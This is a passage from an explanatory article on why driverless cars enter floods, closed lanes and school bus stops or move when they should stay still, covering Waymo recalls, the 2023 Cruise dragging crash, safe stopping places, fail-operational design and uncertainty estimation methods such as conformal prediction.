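Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one wrongly enters a closure, the next is likely to do the same, whereas a second human driver might read the cones correctly. Waymo can send a correction to the whole fleet, but this prevents repeat errors only if someone notices the first one and acts before other cars arrive. In April and May, Waymo began its reviews the day after the largest clusters, by which time five cars had entered closures in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area.

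The counts also don't show whether the June update helped. Thirteen cars entered closures in about five weeks in spring, and 11 in about six weeks in autumn, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many closures they passed correctly in each period. The spring count is also incomplete, because Waymo wrote that it had considered "these and other events" when it restricted freeway driving in May.

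### School buses

In the school bus cases, unlike the others, the cars had already stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's fullest description of how one of these failures happened.

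Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. Waymo released the new version on 20 August 2025, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus and then predict that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. One of the planner's goals required the car to stay still, and another required it to clear the path. The planner prioritized clearing the path, so the car drove past the bus while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

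The error began with a prediction that the bus was about to move, and the planning software then wrongly acted on it. A bus with its stop arm out is not usually about to move, so the prediction was probably wrong in many of these cases. Even if it was right, making a bus wait a few seconds does much less harm than driving past while children cross. Waymo's fix now gives staying stopped priority over not blocking other vehicles, which can work even when the prediction is still wrong.

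The case also shows why testing each part separately may miss a fault. The rule about priority vehicles seemed harmless before August, and the new prediction method may have been better overall. The unsafe behaviour appeared only when a car used both beside a school bus.

Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and began sending out an urgent fix on 5 November, which reached every affected car by 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Police or other authorities had issued 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, when the update was still rolling out. Waymo reported no collisions and said that sensors and collision avoidance had kept working as the cars passed the buses.

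Working sensors would reduce the risk of hitting a child but would not make the manoeuvre acceptable. A child behind the bus is hidden from the car's sensors and can step out too close for the car to brake in time. The rule to stay stopped protects children in those cases, so collision avoidance cannot replace it.

The fix may not have solved the wider problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Some may have had causes that a correct repair to the ranking would not address, including wrong answers from remote staff.

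### Four mechanisms

The cases suggest four reasons a driverless car might continue when it should have refused. The filings do not give enough detail to match every incident to a reason, and some incidents probably had more than one.

| Mechanism | Clearest case | Where the failure lay | What a repair must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software does not recognise the hazard | Phoenix ramp closures | Perception | Detection of signs, cones and other markers |
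| The software recognises the hazard but does not stop | San Antonio flood | Planning | The response to a possible hazard |
| Another goal outranks the stop | School buses | Prediction and planning | The order of priorities |
| Limits on where the car may go rely on late or incomplete information | Atlanta flood | Map and operating limits | The information, or the limit's dependence on it |

The rest of the system cannot easily correct a recognition failure. If the perception system classifies a closed lane as open, the planner's rules for closed lanes will not apply, however cautious they are. Recognition failures may also explain some earlier Waymo collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes cars running software from before November 2024 that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. No one was injured. A thin chain across a driveway is hard for sensors to detect,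 but Waymo did not report a cause, so the cars may have detected some of these barriers and misjudged them.

Better detection would have made little difference in San Antonio, because the car already had a warning. To fix the problem, developers have to specify how much evidence of deep water requires a stop. Requiring less evidence would make cars stop needlessly more often.

It is not always clear whether a car kept driving because its software had no instruction to stop or because another risk outweighed that instruction. Waymo's published description is consistent with both explanations. In the invented flood calculation, the planner drives on because it gives more weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. If Waymo's software did something similar, the flood resembles the school bus cases, and engineers would have to change the weights. If the software had no instruction to stop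 for water on those roads, they would have to add one.

Late or incomplete information only brings the car to the hazard. A robotaxi reaches a flooded street because an alert came too late, or a closed ramp because the closure was missing from its data. It continues into danger only if its onboard software also fails.

Tandon and colleagues attributed only one of the eleven incidents in their review to perception alone, but these cases are more mixed. Waymo said its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, and poor recognition may also have contributed to the incidents in the Bay Area and in the autumn. From the outside, a car that fails to see a closure can look the same as one that sees it and drives on. Neither the review nor these cases provide enough evidence to conclude that perception is a minor problem or that it is the main one.

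### Is the problem specific to Waymo?

Many of the documented cases involve Waymo because it has a large fleet and must report its defects publicly. Other operators have had similar failures. In August 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, drove into wet concrete at a San Francisco construction site and got stuck. A city spokesperson said cones and workers with flags had marked the site. In August 2025 a robotaxi from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. The passenger was unhurt.

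In both cases, as in a flood, the danger was in the road surface. Wet concrete, still water and pits don't stick up above the road, so software that mainly looks for objects to avoid can miss them.

Simple geometry shows why a pit is hard to see from a distance. Take an invented case in which a sensor sits 2 metres above the road and a pit is 2 metres across. When the near edge is a distance *d* away, the lowest line of sight over that edge meets the far wall at a depth of

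2 × 2/*d* = 4/*d* metres.

The sensor can see only the top 8 centimetres of the pit's far wall from 50 metres away, and 40 centimetres from 10 metres. A car at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop under moderate braking, so it would have to recognise the pit from a thin strip of that wall. Slower traffic has more time, and barriers around a pit are much easier to see than the pit itself.

Neither company appears to have published a technical explanation as detailed as Waymo's school bus filing. The Chongqing car may have failed to recognise the pit, or it may have recognised something and continued. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens or which operator is worse, but they make it unlikely that the whole problem comes from something specific to Waymo's design.

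### Why did the repairs not hold?

School bus violations continued after the 2025 update, and cars entered closed freeway lanes after the updates of June and November 2026. One explanation is that engineers fixed the sequence of events they had found, but other sequences led to the same behaviour. The update to the ranking of priorities would not help a car that failed to notice the stop arm. Another is that a growing fleet meets more buses and closures, so violations can continue even if each encounter has become safer. A later software release can also bring back an old problem or create a new one, as the August 2025 release did.

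Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed without knowing how often the cars encountered floods and closed roads. The freeway evidence suggests that the problem is not a single missing rule, because Waymo changed its cars' recognition, priorities and speed together in June, and cars still entered coned-off lanes in November.

Keeping cars off freeways altogether is a cruder fix, but it needs far less from the software, which only has to identify which roads are freeways, and that rarely changes. Rivers compares this approach with the restrictions Waymo adopted after the San Antonio flood. Those restrictions, however, apply only when the risk is high, so a person or system has to recognise the risk in time. A permanent ban on the same roads would have removed that need, but it would also have kept cars off them in dry weather.

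While Waymo's freeway pause lasts, its cars cannot enter closed freeway lanes. The pause also makes some trips slower or impossible, and it moves the cars onto ordinary streets, which have their own construction zones, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's recall filings do not compare the risks of freeway trips with those of the trips that replace them, so they do not show whether the pause makes passengers and other road users safer overall.

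## When is stopping the dangerous choice?

Stopping can keep a car out of a flood or a closed lane, but the place where it stops has its own risks. In practice, a "minimal risk condition" is a judgement about one place at one moment, although the term suggests a fixed state. A road shoulder that is a good place to wait in daylight may be dangerous an hour later in fog.

Software can also wrongly move a car that has already stopped in the best place available. This happened in San Francisco in 2023, while a woman was trapped under the car.

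### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9.29 that evening an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose January 2024 report came with a separate technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both. Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for more than 25 years.

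| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk while the robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, by which time it has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without having braked |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, and from then on identifies her only intermittently |
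| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it; braking at this instant would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her along the road |
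| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that brings the car gradually to a halt |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on, with a tyre on her leg |

She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

The robotaxi's software had calculated paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. It therefore had no forecast of where the impact would send her. It eventually braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, which it was programmed to treat as a possible pedestrian.

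The software determined the type of collision from the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. By then the woman was so close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidar. The software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, which triggered the pull-over. A mapping error also contributed. One of the side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as a person.

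Pulling over is a standard safety manoeuvre and might have been sensible if another car had scraped the robotaxi's door, but here the robotaxi should have stayed still. The software had braked for something it treated as a possible person and then registered a collision, which was reason enough not to move, even without locating the woman. Even according to the technical analysis, an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

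The dragging ended because her body held the car back and made a front wheel spin. The software classified this as a loss of control over the car's motion and slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise the pull-over might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman recommends assuming that the investigation shows Cruise as favourably as possible, since Cruise paid for it. That makes the damaging details above more credible. But heavy redactions remove much of the detail, including most of the reasoning behind the pull-over rule.

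### Should the car have waited?

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) proposes that after a crash with a pedestrian, a car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. The Cruise robotaxi requested help but started to pull over without waiting for an answer.

A short wait might have been enough. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the pull-over began, and could see and hear what had happened. But they described it as a "minor collision", so Cruise's response team first classed the crash as minor. A person asked only whether a crash looks serious could therefore clear a car to move when it should not. Under Koopman's stricter condition, the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous.

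The drawback of waiting is that the car blocks a lane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 collisions in which the software cannot rule out that the car has hit a person, and that someone is trapped in five of them. Waiting one minute each time would block lanes for about 17 hours in total and could prevent five people from being dragged. On a 25 mph street like the one in San Francisco, that seems well worth it. If all the collisions happened in live freeway lanes, and each minute there had a 1 in 200 chance of causing another serious crash, waiting would cause about five crashes, which would largely cancel the benefit.

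Koopman thinks a brief wait is justified whatever the public pressure to keep roads clear. He suspects that this pressure may have led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, though the redacted report does not confirm it. The pressure was real. Two months before the crash, the public radio station KALW (2023) reported that San Francisco's fire department had tracked 55 cases of interference by driverless cars in six months. Some cars had blocked firehouse driveways or failed to move, and the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles."

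If Koopman is right, Cruise's rule to clear the lane after a breakdown reduced one kind of wrongful refusal, but it also made the car move after a collision when it should have stayed stopped. Such a rule needs an exception for when someone may be lying in the lane.

### Comparing stopping places

The table compares eight places where a car might stop. The third column assumes that the car can still sense its surroundings and steer.

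| Place | Why stopping there is dangerous | What is usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Live freeway lane | Fast traffic arrives from behind | Continue slowly to the shoulder or an exit |
| Freeway shoulder | Traffic passes close by, and leaving requires a merge at high speed | Stay, but arrange a quick recovery |
| Junction | The car blocks two roads and may be hit from the side | Clear the junction, then stop |
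| Rail crossing | A train cannot steer and may be unable to stop | Enter only if there is room beyond; if caught, leave at once |
| Tram track along a street | Trams approach along the car's own path, and kerbs may block the way off | Leave at the first gap |
| Tunnel | There may be no shoulder, smoke can collect, and the remote connection may fail | Drive out before stopping |
| Path of an ambulance or fire engine | Someone elsewhere waits longer for help | Move aside, even to a place where the car would not normally stop |
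| Edge of rising water | The water can reach the car | Back away to higher ground |

#### Traffic and water

The danger of stopping on a road depends largely on the speed of the traffic behind. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stopped car and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 104 metres from 65 mph. If a bend or a tunnel wall hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 metres away, only the slower driver can stop in time.

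Stopping at the edge of a flood is usually right at first, but it may not stay right for long. On a road that slopes at 2 percent, a rise of one centimetre moves the water's edge half a metre up the road. At a hypothetical rate of one centimetre a minute, the water would reach a car stopped two metres away in four minutes and one stopped ten metres away in 20 minutes. Reversing early is much safer than waiting for advice with the front wheels near the water.

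#### Rails

Railway lines leave even less time. US federal rules generally require the signals at a rail crossing to give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives. With the minimum warning, a car stopped on the rails that needs five seconds to clear them has at most 15 seconds to get an answer from remote staff. The wait that Koopman recommends after a collision would be a serious mistake on the rails.

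On 17 November 2026 a driverless Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks near a station in downtown San Diego. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports, reports that the car reversed through the lowered gate arm while the warning lights flashed. It damaged the barrier, and there were no reports of a train hitting the car. Reversing through the gate was probably the best move the car had left. If it had entered the crossing without room to leave, that was the more serious error, but the published accounts do not establish why it stopped there.

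Ten months earlier, on 7 January, a Waymo with a passenger on board stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* describes a resident's video in which trains approach from both directions, the passenger gets out and the car then reverses down the tracks. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* says the car continued along the tracks near another train, and lists no collision or injury. A car on a crossing can clear the rails by moving a few metres, but one that has turned onto the line may have to drive some distance along it before it can leave, so moving does not immediately make it safer.

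### Blocking an ambulance

A car that stops in the street may do no harm until someone urgently needs to get past. Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in Austin's nightlife district, and the first emergency call came at 1.58. About eight minutes later, according to an ambulance service commander quoted in The Austin Chronicle, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims. The ambulance had to take another route.

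Accounts of what the car was doing differ slightly. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes footage in which the car inches forward without clearing the way, until a police officer gets in and drives it off. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to get out of the way. Both accounts can be true, because a car halfway through a U-turn lies across the street and, for a few seconds, blocks more of the road than it did before the turn. If it pauses at that point, the road stays blocked even though the car was moving to make room.

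The effect on the victims seems to have been small. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that local emergency officials did not think the car had significantly hindered the response, and that the officer moved it within two minutes of arriving. But moving it that quickly depended on a nearby officer being free to deal with a car during a mass shooting. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) noted that no remote Waymo agent stepped in to help. It also counted complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos in the city since July 2024, though that total covers more than blocked ambulances.

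The delays were worse during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when requests for remote help overwhelmed Waymo's staff. At least three stopped Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the original fire at the power company, PG&E.

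In July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, told developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some vehicles had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes. NHTSA called the inability to handle these situations a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the vehicle lacks an ability it needs even when nothing has broken. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

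Emergency vehicles are a hard case because neither stopping nor continuing is a safe default. In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The robotaxi should have stopped, but the Austin car needed to keep moving until it had left a gap wide enough for the ambulance. Software that simply brakes when it detects a siren would have helped in the Cruise case but might still have blocked the ambulance in Austin.

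California has since introduced a rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The rule would cover the 40-minute ambulance delay if a single car caused all of it, but not a blockage of a few minutes like the one in Austin, even though a few minutes can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding heavily.

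### How does a vehicle leave its stopping place?

Much of the engineering work on minimal risk manoeuvres ends when the car stops. In an August 2026 analysis that starts from that point, Kröger and Brettin consider three options for the remote operator, who can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or have it "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities.

European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This suits a car that pulled over for heavy rain and can continue when the rain ends. It works less well when the cause remains but the place becomes dangerous. Read literally, the rule would keep a car with a failed sensor on a rail crossing, unless one argues that a car stopped there was never in a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin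 found that the regulations give no guidance for a car whose fault nobody can clear on the spot.

Moving again after a stop can also be dangerous. Even when a car on a motorway shoulder is working properly again, the operator may judge that merging from a standstill into fast traffic is more dangerous than staying. Other drivers may also expect the car to stay where it is, and its sudden movement could confuse them.

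To explore these decisions, Kröger and Brettin drew scenario trees for five of the possible reasons for a stop, including a failure of the car's internal power supply. Each tree starts from the cause and branches at yes-or-no questions, such as whether the remote connection still works. Up to eight knowledgeable participants built the trees in two brainstorming sessions. In most cases the car could stop, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with part of its driving system defective. The trees show which situations can arise but not how common they would be, because they include no probabilities.

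In the hardest cases, staying and moving both carry more risk than people would accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury for each stop. A car is stopped on a motorway shoulder where the risk is 1 in 100,000 per minute, and a recovery truck will take 30 minutes. The risk of staying is about 3 in 10,000, and the risk of limping to the next exit is 2 in 10,000. The car should limp to the exit, even though both options exceed the operator's limit.

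If the truck could arrive in eight minutes, the risk of staying would fall to 0.8 in 10,000, and the same shoulder would become acceptable. Whether a stopping place is acceptable therefore depends partly on where the operator keeps its recovery trucks. According to earlier work that Kröger and Brettin cite, judging a minimal risk condition likewise requires considering how often cars need it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the stop.

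Kröger and Brettin limit their analysis to privately used cars and note that a shoulder might not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. A car park is normally among the best places to stop, but it might not have room for them either. One stopped car would hardly have mattered in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show on 4 July 2026, but KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck there and blocked it for hours.

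### Shutting down or limping on

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault makes it stop its normal function and enter a safe state. If a traditional railway signal loses power, for example, it shows red or goes dark, the driver stops, and the signalling keeps other trains out of that section of track. A stopped car has no such protection from the traffic behind it, so shutting down is fail-safe only where the car can stop safely.

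The simplest response to a fault is to brake in a straight line, which requires very little working equipment. Brettin and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings cannot be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a manoeuvre might end in a minimal risk condition, but so might any other. To minimise risk, the system has to consider what is around the car and estimate the danger of each path it could take.

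This limits what a company can claim about its cars, as does Smith's objection to counting every stop as a minimal risk condition. The car needs working brakes, and sensors and a computer that survive the fault. Even these are not enough. The Cruise robotaxi was analysing its surroundings when it pulled over, but its analysis was wrong.

A fail-operational system still works well enough after a fault to keep the car driving for a while, so that it can clear a junction or reach a shoulder. Brettin and colleagues use the narrower term "fail-degraded" for a system that still does its job safely but less well than normal. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) likewise says that a safe state can include driving on, provided that the car stays within its abilities and keeps a safe speed and distance. For example,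 a car with a failed long-range sensor might still be safe at 15 mph.

Continuing to drive requires redundancy, a second way to perform each essential function. Bagschik and colleagues note that this applies to every component the fallback relies on, including the car's internal communication network. For example, if two computers share a power supply and it fails, the spare computer fails too.

In an example with invented numbers, a pull-over depends on five components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the manoeuvre. The chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 200. If every component has a backup that fails independently, the chance that some component and its backup both fail is about 1 in 200,000. But if one failure in ten disables both copies, for example because they contain the same software error, that chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, a hundred times higher than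 with independent backups.

Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend diversity as well as duplication. They point to the nuclear industry, where adding more identical units could not achieve extremely low failure rates, and plants needed emergency generators of different designs. In a car, diversity might mean a radar that backs up a camera, or a second program written separately from the first. Diversity adds cost and complexity, and each addition can introduce new faults.

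Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated system that only performs the minimal risk manoeuvre. They have in mind a car that a remote operator guides through a construction site because its driving system cannot handle the site alone. If the connection drops, the operator can no longer control the car, and its own driving system is already outside its limits. They would permit remote operation only where the dedicated system could still bring the car to an adequate stop.

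Redundancy alone would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure, so a second copy of the same collision software would presumably have registered the same side impact. A different check might have kept the car still, such as a rule against moving after a collision if a pedestrian tracked seconds earlier has disappeared.

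## How can a vehicle detect that it does not know enough?

A rule that keeps a car still, or turns it away from a flood, works only if the car can detect that its picture of the road is unreliable. This is hard on a flooded street, for example, because a camera can record the water's surface but not its depth, its current or the state of the road beneath.

Small differences in water depth matter because an electric car's battery may overheat uncontrollably in water deeper than about 15 to 25 cm, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026). *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) says that current perception systems mostly fail to detect standing water and cannot estimate its depth. The claim about detection is too sweeping, since the Waymo in San Antonio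 detected the flood before driving into it, but a vehicle can detect water without knowing how deep it is.

### Three kinds of not knowing

Engineers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty remains no matter how many examples a model trains on. Two brown pools can look identical although one is 10 cm deep and the other 40 cm, so a model that receives only the picture can at best estimate the probability of each depth. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more data could supply. A model trained on three photographs of flooded roads will estimate these probabilities poorly, and another 3,000 photographs should improve its estimates.

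Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add a third kind of uncertainty for automated driving, ontological uncertainty, in which the model leaves out something relevant altogether. If the model's only categories are road, pavement, vehicle and person, it has to classify water as one of them. Gansch and Adee compare this to astronomers who refine the orbits of two planets with every observation, until a third planet missing from their model pulls both off course.

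More data of the same sort would not have warned the astronomers. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), an essay whose prose an AI model generated under Fauriat's direction, argues that a model's error bars do not reflect anything outside the model's categories.

The distinction between the first two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the equipment. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that an extra measurement can reduce even supposedly irreducible uncertainty. A depth post beside the road, for example, would let a camera tell the 10 cm pool from the 40 cm one.

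### How well do sensors detect water?

Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *FRED*. They drove a car with cameras, lidar and precise positioning up to the water at five places around Brisbane, Australia, and collected about 5,340 samples. The lidar often got no return from most of the water.

They then tested how well image models could outline the water. The score is the area where the predicted and real water overlap, as a percentage of the total area the two cover, so 100 is perfect. They trained one model, DeepLab, on the puddles at Mount Cotton and ran it at the other sites. V-Flood, an existing model for urban flood video, had not been trained on any of the five sites.

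| Site | Type of water | DeepLab | V-Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Cotton (DeepLab's training site) | Puddles | 86.9 | 30.3 |
| Cambogan | Major flooding | 31.1 | 19.4 |
| Holmview | Major flooding | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| Pullenvale | Running stream | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| Dairy Creek | Major flooding | 6.9 | 43.4 |

DeepLab scored high at Mount Cotton, where it was trained, so the score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new roads. The models also detected distant water less reliably than nearby water, which is a serious weakness in a car that needs 53 metres to stop. Shadows and uneven surfaces caused false alarms. The drop in performance from puddles to floods is large, though the test covered only five sites in one region and a robotaxi company may have better software.

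None of these scores measures water depth. To train a model to estimate it, *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning* used a game engine to render 2.81 million images of flooded streets, with the water rising in steps of 1 or 5 cm. Rendering gives exact depths without anyone driving into a flood, but a model may learn how the engine draws water, which could differ from how real water looks.

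### Confidence scores and calibration

The cheapest warning sign is the confidence that a model already attaches to its answer. A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of smooth brown water gets raw scores of 4 for "road", 1 for "pavement" and 0 for "vehicle". The formula gives "road" a probability of 94 percent, which means only that "road" fits much better than the other two labels.

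Calibration checks such figures against results. Engineers take labelled scenes that the model did not train on, group them by stated confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. If the model is right less often than its stated confidence implies, they can divide all the raw scores by a constant before applying the formula. Dividing by 2 lowers the 94 percent to 74 percent. "Road" still comes first, so the correction makes the model less confident but no better at recognising water.

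A model that is well calibrated on average can also be badly calibrated for one kind of scene. Suppose a model calls 200 scenes passable with 90 percent confidence and is correct on 180 of them, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If ten of those scenes were floods and it was correct on only one, its accuracy was 10 percent in the scenes that mattered most.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. The procedure has four steps.

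1. Collect labelled scenes that the model did not train on. These are the calibration examples.
2. Give each one an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label.
3. Choose a target error rate α. With *n* examples, sort the scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new scene, keep every label whose error score would be no higher than the threshold.

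With 99 calibration examples and a 5 percent error target, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest error score. If that score is 0.80, the set keeps every label with a probability of at least 20 percent. If a new scene gets 5 percent for "dry", 65 percent for "shallow water" and 30 percent for "deep water", the set contains both water labels, so the car has detected water but has not determined how deep it is.

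The same method gives a range for a measured quantity, which *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) defines as the estimate plus or minus the threshold error. If the 95th smallest error in a depth model is 12 cm and the model estimates 10 cm, the range runs from 0 to 22 cm. That range extends well into depths that put an electric car's battery at risk, even though the estimate alone looks safe.

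#### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration scenes and the new scene were equally likely to come in any order. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the rank of the new score is then uniformly distributed. Leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest). It falls at or below the threshold whenever its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95 in 100.

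This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model produces larger errors and a higher threshold, so its sets contain more labels and narrow down the answer less.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with robots. A language model proposed four next steps, and the researchers added a fifth, "an option not listed here". They used 400 calibration examples to set the threshold. If one option remained in the set, the robot carried it out, and if several remained, it asked a person. For example, if a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter and the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it should ask which one.

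In 50 trials of a sorting task with a target success rate of 75 percent, a real robot arm achieved 74 percent, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. It asked at 58 percent of steps, while a simpler way of building the sets, tuned to plan equally well, needed help at 72 percent. In a kitchen task, switching to a language model biased towards certain answer letters raised the share of cases needing help from 67 to 86 percent, though the method still met its target.

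Ren and colleagues assumed that the text description of the scene was accurate and that the person answered correctly. The first assumption can fail in a flood, because if the perception system has already labelled the water "road", none of the proposed steps will concern water.

#### Why a first flood breaks it

Suppose that all 99 calibration scenes come from dry weather and the next scene is a flood. The 100 scenes are no longer exchangeable, because the flood could only have come last. The model might assign the water a probability of 96 percent for "dry", 3 percent for "shallow water" and 1 percent for "deep water". The prediction set contains only "dry". The error score for the true label, "deep water", is 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.80, but the car cannot compute that score without knowing the true label.

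A result in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which concerns optimisation software and not driving, shows how fast the guarantee weakens. Let ρ be the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The chance that the set contains the right answer is then at least

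1 − α − ρ.

If the old conditions never included floods and the new scene is certain to be a flood, ρ is 1. The formula then gives a lower bound of −5 percent on the success rate, which guarantees nothing.

The guarantee covers all scenes together, so the car could meet it and still be wrong about every flood. If one new scene in 200 is a flood and the rest are like the calibration scenes, ρ is at most 0.005, and the guarantee drops only from 95 to 94.5 percent. Engineers could calibrate on floods separately, but with a 5 percent error target they would need at least 19 flood scenes. With fewer, the required position is beyond the largest score, so the set has to include every label.

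Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that exchangeability is difficult to verify and often fails in practice. Consecutive frames from one drive are an example, since 99 pictures of the same street are far from 99 separate tests. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tried to keep the guarantee when conditions change by using a generative model of the new conditions and allowing for a gap between that model and reality. Their method kept simulated vehicles safe under several kinds of change, but it needs a useful model of the change, which is unavailable for a hazard nobody has thought of.

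### Disagreement among several models

A car therefore needs some separate sign that a scene is unfamiliar. One approach is to train several models on the same task, with different starting values or different samples of the data, and compare their answers. Training leads the models to agree on familiar roads, but their answers may differ on unfamiliar ones.

Comparing several models' estimates can distinguish two situations that have the same average. Suppose four models use a picture to estimate the chance that a pool of water is passable. If all four estimates are 50 percent, the models agree that the picture is inconclusive. If two are 95 percent and two are 5 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the models have learned different things, and more training data might resolve the disagreement.

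Noise and unfamiliarity are harder to separate in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which measures meant to capture noise detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures of disagreement did. A high reading is therefore a reason for caution, but weak evidence about whether noise or an unfamiliar input caused it.

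Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied the idea to driving. Each of their models estimated how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path, and the warning signal was the variance of those estimates:

*u*(path) = Var[log *q*ₖ(path | scene)],

where *q*ₖ is the estimate from model *k*. With invented logarithms of −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, the variance is below 0.01. If the third model gives −6 instead, because it alone learned something that makes the path look wrong, the variance rises above 5.

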